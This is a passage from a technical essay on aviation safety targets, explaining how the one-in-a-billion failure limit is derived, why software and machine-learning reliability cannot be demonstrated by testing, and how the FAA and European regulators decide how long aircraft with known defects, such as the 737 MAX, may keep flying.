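Four of IATA's eight accidents involved turboprops, which Boeing does not count. Boeing also left out Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because the international group that classifies accidents had listed its cause as unknown or undetermined. Including that flight would bring Boeing's total to four, the same as IATA's count for jets.

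To compare the record with the one-in-a-billion limit, it has to be in flight hours. Commercial jets had flown 1.26 billion hours by the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and 1.97 billion by the end of 2025, according to Boeing. Subtracting the hours for 2015, which were probably a little under 60 million, leaves roughly 650 million for the ten years from 2016 to 2025. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in those years:

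31 / 650,000,000 = about 1 in 21 million per flight hour

### Whether a hundred is the right number

With 100 catastrophic conditions at the limit on each of those jets, system failures alone would have caused about 65 catastrophic accidents in ten years. There were 31 fatal accidents from all causes, and only 24 of them destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. Airliners must therefore have fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions, or most must be well below the limit.

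If systems still cause a tenth of fatal accidents, they caused about three of the 31, as many as five failure conditions would cause if each occurred at the one-in-a-billion limit. Even if systems caused half of the accidents, that would correspond to only 24 such conditions. These figures are averages over many types of aircraft, including older designs, so a dangerous new type could go unnoticed.

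The count also depends on how engineers divide up the failures. According to Vincent, only a few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, or losing all the cockpit displays when the pilots cannot see outside. But many system failures could lead to a loss of control. If an analyst treats loss of control as one condition, the combined probability of all its causes must stay within one in a billion. If the analyst instead lists 20 conditions at system level, the limit applies to each separately, and the permitted total is 20 times higher. Nuclear release targets avoid this problem because they cover all accident sequences combined.

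Modern designs make the count even harder. The FAA notes that aircraft systems are much more integrated than they were in 1970, when it set its original criteria. A computer that runs several functions may merge once-separate failures into one condition, but its connections may also create new combinations of failures that nobody had to consider before.

The FAA has not revised the figure of 100 or the limit based on it. Repeating the British calculation with the recent record would give a much lower limit:

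1/21,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = about 1/21,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA keeps the old values on the grounds that the safety achieved in service is still acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of the whole system, but it gives little support to the number itself, because the good record also reflects backup systems, pilot training, maintenance and the other rules.

### Smaller aircraft

The same method gives looser limits for aircraft with worse accident records and simpler systems. Suppose a class of light aircraft has a severe accident once in 10,000 hours, a tenth of these come from systems, and each aircraft has ten catastrophic failure conditions:

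1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per flight hour

That is a thousand times looser than the airliner limit, even though the reasoning is the same. A regulator could defend it by arguing that few people are on board and that the systems would be no more dangerous than before. But a class of aircraft with a bad record would then get a lenient limit because of that record.

But smaller aircraft do not always get a looser limit. Vincent reported in 2021 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft carry far fewer people than an airliner, but a crash could also kill people on the ground.

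The limit is the same for all airliners, whether a failure would kill two people on board or 300.

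## Whether one in a billion can be demonstrated

The most direct way to check a claimed failure rate is to run the equipment and count the failures, but nobody can run it long enough to check a rate of one in a billion per hour.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is:

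chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

If a test of T hours produces no failures, engineers can rule out the rates that would have made such a result unlikely. By convention, they reject any rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate is the one for which e^(−λT) = 0.05, so:

1. λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
2. T = 3 / λ = 3 billion hours, if λ is one in a billion per hour

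A single unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate the required 3 billion hours without a failure, and a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

| Experience without a failure | Hours | Highest rate still plausible (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,900 per hour |
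| Ten units for a year | 87,600 | 1 in 29,000 |
| A fleet of 1,000 aircraft for a year | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| All commercial jets for a year, at the 2025 level | 78 million | 1 in 26 million |
| All commercial jet flying up to the end of 2025 | 1.97 billion | 1 in 660 million |

Even a part that had flown on every commercial jet in history without failing would fall short of the demonstration.

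For hardware, engineers get around this problem with redundancy. Showing that a component fails no more than once in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, which airlines can accumulate in service. If the component has a backup that is rarely out of action, and the two fail independently, together they can reach one failure in a billion hours. But two computers running the same program do not fail independently, because an input that triggers a mistake in one triggers it in the other.

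### Why software defeats the usual methods

Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the first day. It can still have a failure rate because the inputs it receives from the outside world are unpredictable, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If each input has the same small chance p of triggering a fault, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is approximately 1 − e^(−Kpt). This is the exponential model again, with a rate of Kp.

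Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. If a program exactly met this target, testing ten copies at once until the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average.

They then looked at whether debugging could shorten the test. Developers find a fault, fix it and test again, and a statistical model extrapolates the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed faults. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The equivalent times for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

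Faster testing helps if the program normally receives few inputs. If it receives one a day and testers can run ten a second, the test takes 1.3 years. But a flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so faster testing would save little time.

Another approach is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as one in 100 per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million test cases, failed together far more often than independence would imply.

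Tests can reveal shared failures in unreliable programs, but they cannot rule them out in very reliable ones. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92 per cent chance of revealing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

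The calculations assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant, but Butler and Finelli note that if it changed, even more testing would be needed. Their case against models of joint failure is less conclusive, because they concede that someone might find a formula that uses only quantities measurable with moderate testing, though they think this unlikely.

### What prior evidence can add

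Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it and how. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how far this knowledge could reduce the testing needed. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as test results come in.

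For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a ten-hour flight without failing, but only a 50 per cent chance of getting through another 1,000 hours. To have a 50 per cent chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must already have done so for a billion hours.

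In the simplest version of the model, prior knowledge works like a credit of b failure-free hours before the test starts:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

An engineer may want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but be able to test it for only 1,000 hours. The engineer must then start with as much confidence in the system as 999,000 failure-free hours would justify, so the test adds almost nothing to that confidence.

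A developer's record does not justify a credit of that size. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1-in-12 chance that the next product falls short. Even that figure assumes someone has established that the earlier products were ultra-reliable. A mathematical proof that a program is correct is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence supports only a somewhat stronger claim.

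*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returns to the question and gives more weight to the belief that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no faults. Good development practice aims for this, so it is evidence of perfection rather than of a particular low failure rate.

This can change the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, but have no idea how often such a fault would cause a failure if there were one. The program then flies for 3.7 million hours without failing.

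| If there is a fault, it causes a failure once in | Chance that 3.7 million hours pass without a failure | Average failure rate after those hours, given the 99 per cent belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 3.7 million hours | 37 per cent | 1 in a billion per hour |
| 100 million hours | 96 per cent | About 1 in 10 billion per hour |

The worst case is a fault rare enough to have gone undetected but frequent enough to add significant risk, and even then the average failure rate is one in a billion. A fleet flying 3 million hours a year would reach this point in about 15 months instead of 1,000 years.

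The 99 per cent is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Passengers would also be on board during the first 15 months of flying, and any later change to the program would put the 99 per cent in doubt again.

### How certification treats software

Regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software. Under DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, each program gets a development assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A covers catastrophic conditions, B hazardous, C major, D minor, and E those with no effect on safety. For higher levels, developers must do more reviews and tests, and people other than the programmers must check more of the results. At level A, for example, tests must show that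 each condition in a decision in the code can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Numerical requirements were considered for the standard and rejected. The 1992 draft, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, concludes that no existing method could estimate the probability of software errors reliably enough. The current version also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. An applicant's figure of one in a billion therefore covers equipment failures, and holds only if the software contains no fault that could cause the same catastrophe.

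Littlewood and Strigini object that this method replaces a requirement nobody can verify, but does not show that the software meets it. Developers follow more demanding practices for more critical software, but little evidence links those practices to a failure rate. A program can also do exactly what its requirements specify and still be dangerous, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers make explicit claims about dependability, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

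Defenders of the standard use Littlewood and Strigini's own result to argue that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, the standard should not require it. Some engineers go further and think that estimating software failure probabilities wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail. They think regulators and the public should know if the probabilistic argument shows that confidence is low.

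The defenders are right that an invented number would be worse than none, but this does not show that level A software is good enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The evidence that it is good enough is the service record of earlier software, which is weaker evidence for a program that does something new.

Designers can also rely less on software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. By the formula above, about 30,000 failure-free test demands would support a claim of one failure in 10,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this restraint did not last. By 2011, the protection system of the proposed British EPR was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once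 in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

### The batteries of the Boeing 787

Predictions about hardware can also fail when the hardware is new. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries because existing rules did not fully cover their hazards. Each aircraft had two large batteries of the same model, made by GS Yuasa of Japan, with eight cells each.

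According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the American accident investigators, the NTSB, Boeing classed a battery failure as catastrophic if it released smoke and fire, and as hazardous if it released smoke or gas without fire. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire and required protection that would make an overcharge extremely improbable. It estimated that cells would vent, or release their contents, about once in 10 million flight hours.

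On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery vented on another 787, on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. Nobody died in either incident. The FAA grounded US 787s. By then, the world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in service.

At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was one event in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events give only a rough estimate, but even the low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is more than 40 times the prediction. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

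The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had made by a similar process, none of which had failed. The number of cells was probably not the main weakness, because if all of them had run continuously, two years without a failure would have supported a rate of one in 10 million per hour for an eight-cell battery. But GS Yuasa did not compare how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used or what conditions they would face. It assumed that differences in chemistry would change the effects of a failure but not its probability. Investigators who visited the factory also found that welding produced debris and that inspections could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside the cells, either of which could cause a short circuit.

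Boeing believed that a short circuit would stay within one cell, partly because of a single test. In 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell of a prototype battery, and the neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent. The NTSB (2014) pointed out in a letter to the FAA that the battery was not grounded as it would be on the aircraft, or at its maximum operating temperature. When the investigators repeated the test at 70°C, every cell in the battery failed. In a cooler test with the battery grounded, the failure did not spread, but a large current melted the ground wire. Neither test reproduced all the damage seen at Boston.

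Boeing's redesign made battery cell failures less likely and less able to spread. It also enclosed each battery in a sealed steel box that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The box protects the aircraft even if the estimated failure rate is wrong again.

### Whether experience explains the safety record

The sociologist John Downer argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new type benefits from what engineers have learned from long service and past accidents. In his view, calculations like Boeing's do not make aviation safe.

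The accident record partly supports him. The fatal accident rate for jets fell steeply during the 1960s, well before the FAA adopted numerical limits, so the limits cannot explain the fall. But jets were new and developing quickly then, so learning from accidents probably mattered more than slow change.

Downer's argument also implies that predictions should be least reliable where a design departs from experience, and the 787 battery fits that well. But one case cannot establish a pattern, and digital flight controls, which were also a large change, entered service without reversing the long decline in accidents.

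Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument in 1993 and accepted that a series of small improvements, each with a long service record, could lead to very high reliability if engineers understand how the parts interact. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. In some large software systems, reliability stops improving after many repairs because each new repair is as likely to add a fault as to remove one.

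Service experience can expose large errors in the calculations, but it cannot confirm that one failure condition on one aircraft type meets the one-in-a-billion limit. In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, a condition that occurred 100 times as often as the limit allows would cause an accident about once every three years, so engineers would probably discover it. A condition that occurred ten times as often as the limit allows would cause one about every 33 years, which is longer than the fleet's 25-year life.

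Downer is probably right that the calculations do not prove that airliners are safe, but they may still contribute to safety. To produce them, engineers have to search for single failures, hidden faults and shared causes, and they change the design when they find one. Airliners designed since the 1980s have had both the calculations and the inherited experience, so their accident record cannot show how much each contributed.

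### Machine learning in aircraft

Much of that experience does not apply to machine learning. Engineers write conventional software to meet a list of requirements and can trace each part of the program to one of them. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that requirements may not fully describe such behaviour. EASA (2026) also warned that a model may be sensitive to changes in its data or surroundings, and that people may trust it too much or too little.

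Development assurance relies on tracing requirements, so regulators need to supplement it for AI. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Under EASA's approach, applicants would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test how the model performs on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

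EASA published a further draft of its technical guidance on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comment for ten weeks. Earlier guidance covered systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The new draft also explores systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time, and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Neither the guidance nor the 2025 proposal is binding yet.

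The United States has moved more cautiously. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. In slides on the roadmap, the FAA (2024) planned to proceed step by step and use existing regulation as far as possible. It also distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. But the FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". A final report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

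Engineers can test a learned model like any other fixed program, but they would still need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. If the model keeps learning, hours flown by an earlier version count for less. The argument from perfection is also weaker for learned models, because developers normally expect them to make some errors.

A designer can reduce the problem by limiting what depends on the model, for example by having conventional software check each output against fixed safety limits. This is easier for a model with one narrow task than for a general AI system, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, EASA wants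 the tool to meet standards that match the risk.

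## What regulators do when machines in service fall short

Regulators approve an aircraft partly on predictions, and some of those predictions turn out to be wrong. *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, guidance that the UK Civil Aviation Authority took over from European rules, lists assumptions that certification relies on, including how metal fatigues, how often components fail, and how well crews and mechanics follow instructions. When experience disproves one of these assumptions, the regulator may have to order a repair.

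For aircraft systems, the CAA assumes that a defect makes an aircraft unsafe unless someone can show, using the failure rates seen in service, that the aircraft still meets its limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures. If a failure can stay hidden, the CAA wants a cautious estimate of its probability. If nothing broke but a crew made a mistake, investigators consider whether the design made the mistake easier to make.

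The regulator's order is called an airworthiness directive. It can ground the aircraft at once, but it usually lets airlines keep flying for a limited period before they must make the repair. Some repairs come in stages. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* describes how the American regulator first required airlines to replace suspect control modules on the Airbus A350's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, and restricted which modules they could install. Airbus then developed a modification that removed the unsafe condition, and the FAA issued a new directive in December 2025.

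Regulators let aircraft with a known defect keep flying because a failure can be far more likely than the certification limit allows and still be unlikely on any one flight. A failure at 100 times the limit would destroy an aircraft once in 10 million flight hours. The risk adds up the longer the defect remains, so regulators limit how long it may go uncorrected.

### The European time limits

The European guidance on how quickly to correct a defect is called "Defect correction – Sufficiency of proposed corrective action". Canada's regulator also refers to it, in Transport Canada's *Advisory Circular (AC) No. 521-008*. The method is set out as a formula in AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a presentation from the Spanish Association for Quality:

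risk per hour from the defect × hours flown before repair < K

K is the risk that one aircraft may take on during one repair campaign. For an aircraft with a life of 30,000 hours, the calculation is:

1. Faults in the aircraft may cause a catastrophe once in 10 million hours, which comes to 0.003 expected catastrophes over its life.
2. A quarter of that, 0.00075, is available for periods when the aircraft flies with a known defect.
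3. The aircraft may go through ten such periods, so each one gets 0.000075, or about one in 13,000.

The time allowed is K divided by the risk per hour. The next table applies this formula to several rates, and to an aircraft with a 60,000-hour life, for which K is twice as large. The calendar times assume 3,000 flying hours a year.

| Chance that the defect destroys the aircraft, per hour | Multiple of the one-in-a-billion limit | Time allowed, 30,000-hour life | Time allowed, 60,000-hour life |
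|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 7,500 hours (2.5 years) | 15,000 hours (5 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 750 hours (3 months) | 1,500 hours (6 months) |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 75 hours (9 days) | 150 hours (18 days) |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2,000 | 37.5 hours (4–5 days) | 75 hours (9 days) |

AEC gives the last rate, two per million hours, as an upper boundary.

Suppose that a batch of faulty valves raises the chance of a catastrophe to one in 5 million per hour on an aircraft with a 30,000-hour life:

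0.000075 / (1/5,000,000) = 375 hours

The airline has about six and a half weeks, so it can't simply wait if the manufacturer needs three months to make new valves. But if mechanics can halve the risk by inspecting the old valves, the limit doubles to 750 hours and the new ones arrive in time.

The formula assumes that the risk per hour stays constant, but a growing crack makes it rise. If it rose steadily from one in 10 million to five in 10 million over 750 hours, the aircraft would accumulate three times its allowed risk. AEC's presentation covers how to set the deadline in such cases.

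The allowance also applies to each aircraft, regardless of fleet size. If a repair campaign for a fleet of 500 uses the full allowance, the chance of losing an aircraft before the repairs are finished is about one in 27.

### The American method

The FAA limits the risk to the whole fleet as well as to each person on board. Its method is set out in FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, first issued in 2011 and redrafted in 2025. For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the 2025 draft calculates fleet risk as:

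expected deaths = faults per hour × fleet flying hours × chance that a fault causes an accident × share of occupants killed × people on board

For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA leaves out the last term and calls the result "weighted events". An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one weighted event, and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Without this adjustment, a defect in a small aircraft would look unimportant only because few people were on board.

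Individual risk is the chance per hour that the defect kills a given person on the aircraft:

individual risk = faults per hour × chance that a fault causes an accident × share of occupants killed

The FAA normally uses average values. But if some flights are more dangerous than others, for example because a backup has already failed, it calculates individual risk for those flights, provided at least ten are likely to happen.

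| Measure | Guideline in the 2025 draft | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life of the fleet, without an ordered repair | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events | Deciding whether the defect is a safety issue |
| Individual risk without an ordered repair | 1 in 10 million per hour | Deciding whether the defect is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk during the repair campaign | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events | Setting the longest acceptable campaign |
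| The same, when the campaign is meant to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events | Setting the longest acceptable campaign |
| Individual risk during the campaign | 1 in 1 million per hour | Above this, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual risk during the campaign | 1 in 100,000 per hour | Above this, no passenger flights for any period |

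The urgent levels are high compared with the recent record of about one fatal accident in 21 million hours from all causes. A defect that reaches one in a million per hour adds about 20 times that risk by itself. Below that level, the FAA tells its engineers to correct an unacceptable risk "as soon as reasonably practical", taking account of maintenance schedules and the supply of parts. The longest acceptable campaign is meant as a maximum rather than a target.

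### A worked case from the handbook

In an invented case in the draft, a type of capacitor used in aircraft entertainment systems has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about once per million. One of the nine short circuits burned through the capacitor's metal case. The engineer estimates that one in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrolled fire, that nine in ten of those fires would bring down the aircraft, and that a crash would kill 68 per cent of the people on board.

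1. Chance that a short circuit causes a crash: 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005
2. Flying left for the fleet: 335 aircraft × 2.1 hours a day × 12,053 days = 8.5 million hours
3. Expected short circuits: about 8.8
4. Weighted events: 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68 = 0.03

The result exceeds the guideline of 0.02, so the defect counts as a safety issue. Individual risk is 3.5 per billion hours, far below its guideline. The manufacturer needs a year to prepare the new parts, and airlines get two more years to fit them. If they do so at a steady rate, the average aircraft flies for two years with the defect. The 562 aircraft then in service would accumulate 0.003 weighted events in that time, well within the guideline.

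The defect would cause about five crashes per billion flight hours, five times the limit for a new design, yet the last aircraft to be repaired could fly with it for three years. The European formula would be even more lenient, allowing each aircraft about 14,000 flight hours before repair, or nearly 19 years at this rate of use. That formula does not take fleet size into account, whereas the FAA's fleet guideline would allow a fleet ten times as large only a tenth of the time.

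Some numbers in the draft disagree. The engineer's text gives the chance of a fire as one in 20, but the worksheet gives it as one in four, which would raise the weighted events during the repairs from 0.003 to 0.015, much closer to the guideline. The worksheet also allows 400 days for the whole programme, while the draft's formula gives about 4,800. These discrepancies may be left over from an earlier version, but they show how much can depend on one estimate that no data support.

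### The 2022 review and the new draft

The FAA commissioned a review of the method from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the 2011 handbook nor the order behind it explained how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. The reviewers wanted each risk estimate to include a measure of its uncertainty, such as a confidence interval.

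The National Academies also noted that the method did not refer to the fault trees that manufacturers prepare for certification. An engineer assessing a defect could therefore overlook an earlier analysis of how it might lead to a crash. The reviewers described the method as an initial attempt at systematic assessment and pointed to an apparent conflict with a more general FAA order on managing risk, which the FAA has since replaced.

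The 2025 draft addresses some of this. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an important input depends on judgement, especially if uncertainty is high or the result exceeds two-thirds of a guideline. It also lets engineers use certification data but warns that these may rest on different assumptions. It does not say what the FAA's decision board should do when the high estimate warrants urgent action and the low one does not.

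The draft also warns engineers against deliberately pessimistic estimates, because these could divert limited resources to minor problems. In certification, by contrast, the FAA tells manufacturers to allow for uncertainty conservatively. A best estimate makes sense for ranking hundreds of defects but is harder to defend for deciding whether to ground a fleet.

*FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (Dickstein, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the FAA had released the handbook and a related policy statement as drafts. The FAA does not appear to have finalized either since. The policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, is not legally binding. It describes the risk analysis as one factor among several and lets the FAA issue some directives before the analysis is complete.

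### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most important test of this approach came in 2018, with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The ban on single failures therefore did not apply, and MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful at low speeds.

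On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November to remind pilots of an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing began to redesign the software.

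In December, FAA engineers used the TARAM method to estimate that, without a repair, the defect would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. A House of Representatives committee made the estimate public a year later. Fifteen crashes of aircraft this size would kill well over a thousand people, whereas the guideline in the 2025 draft is three deaths. The aircraft clearly needed a repair, but the FAA judged that it could fly until Boeing had finished one, relying on the directive to protect it in the meantime.

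An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the first accident, killing all 157 people on board. Another false sensor reading had activated MCAS. The crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after that. The FAA, one of the last major regulators to act, followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly.

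Fifteen crashes over a fleet life of several decades means one every two or three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash within 19 weeks would be about 13 per cent. But the FAA's estimate covered a future fleet of several thousand aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying. With a tenth of that future fleet, the chance would be about 1.4 per cent. The FAA had probably underestimated the risk, though the second crash could have been bad luck.

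The number for pilots was probably the weakest. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The crews of both flights had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings as well as the stabiliser.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers and ordered a review of its assumptions about pilots. According to an FAA notice published by GAMA, a manufacturers' association, section 105(a) of the law requires the FAA to check at several points in certification whether changes have made a system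 novel or unusual. MCAS had changed in this way during development without being fully reassessed.

### Reactors built to older standards

Nuclear regulators face a more lasting version of the same problem. Most of the world's reactors predate practical elimination, and their owners cannot easily rebuild a containment or put a core catcher under a vessel already in use. The 2014 European directive therefore makes the objective for new plants a reference for existing ones, whose operators must make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time. Regulators look for such improvements in periodic safety reviews. The Vienna Declaration takes the same approach.

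An aircraft with a known defect has to meet its limit again by a deadline, but an old reactor may never meet the new standard. If an old reactor's chance of a large release is one in 100,000 per year and a new one's is one in a million, running the old one for another 20 years adds 0.00018 to the chance of a release compared with running a new one. That is more than twice the European allowance for one aircraft in one repair campaign, and a large release could affect far more people than an aircraft accident.

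In the United States, the NRC's backfitting rule lets it order an upgrade to an existing plant without weighing the cost if the plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements. Any other upgrade must increase safety substantially and be worth its cost.

Suppose that a modification costs 30 million dollars and cuts the frequency of a 20-billion-dollar accident from five to two per 100,000 years. The plant has 20 years left to run:

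3/100,000 × 20 × 20 billion = 12 million dollars

If these are the only benefits, the upgrade fails the American test even if the NRC considers the safety gain substantial. Under the "reasonably practicable" standard, the owner would probably have to make the upgrade, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

After Fukushima, NRC staff proposed filters for the containment vents of American reactors similar to those that had melted down. The filters would trap much of the radioactivity if operators had to release pressure. The staff acknowledged in 2012 that the calculated benefits did not cover the costs, but argued that other considerations, such as defence in depth, made the filters worthwhile. The commissioners ordered vents that would work during a core melt, but not filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required filters.

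### Whether temporary tolerance is justified

Grounding a fleet strands passengers, and some will drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile. A rushed repair can also do more harm than the defect. Under the European formula, an aircraft awaiting repair takes on a risk of at most one in 13,000. If a hurried modification had a one-in-10,000 chance of introducing a fault that destroyed the aircraft, waiting would be safer.

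Insisting on immediate compliance could also discourage reporting. A manufacturer that expected every defect to ground its fleet would have a strong reason to describe defects as minor. And for most defects, the extra risk of flying until the fix is made is small. A campaign that uses its whole allowance raises a 30,000-hour aircraft's lifetime chance of a fatal accident by about 5 per cent at recent accident rates.

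But the system permits ten such campaigns, and together they would add about 50 per cent. The European allowance is a fraction of a target of one catastrophe in 10 million hours, and airliners now do better than that target even counting all causes. Regulators have not had to defend the full allowance, because few aircraft are likely to use all of it.

Passengers also do not know when they are flying on an aircraft with a known defect. The manufacturer, which would pay for a grounding, supplies much of the data. Industry guidance tries to separate safety from economic interests. SAE's *ARP5150B Safety Assessment of Transport Airplanes in Commercial Service* (2026) covers only safety assessment and leaves out economic decisions. Cost still matters in practice, because the time a repair takes depends on how much the manufacturer and the airlines spend on it.

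Some FAA inspectors have been uncomfortable with this kind of decision. At a conference that the Flight Safety Foundation reported on, a speaker named Frable described their response to an aircraft that has not complied with a directive as "ground it, then fix it, then fly it". He presented this as a habit the FAA had to change, because its inspectors had learned to follow fixed rules and now had to judge risk.

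The inspectors' instinct is most justified just after the first accident in a new fleet, when the estimate of risk is least reliable. Suppose a new type crashes once in its first 500,000 flight hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its crash rate runs from about one in 20 million per flight hour to one in 90,000. The European formula would allow a 30,000-hour aircraft six months of flying at the lowest rate in that range, while the highest is more than five times AEC's upper boundary. Engineers can narrow the range only by understanding the cause, and after the Lion Air crash much of the FAA's confidence depended on an assumption about how pilots would react.

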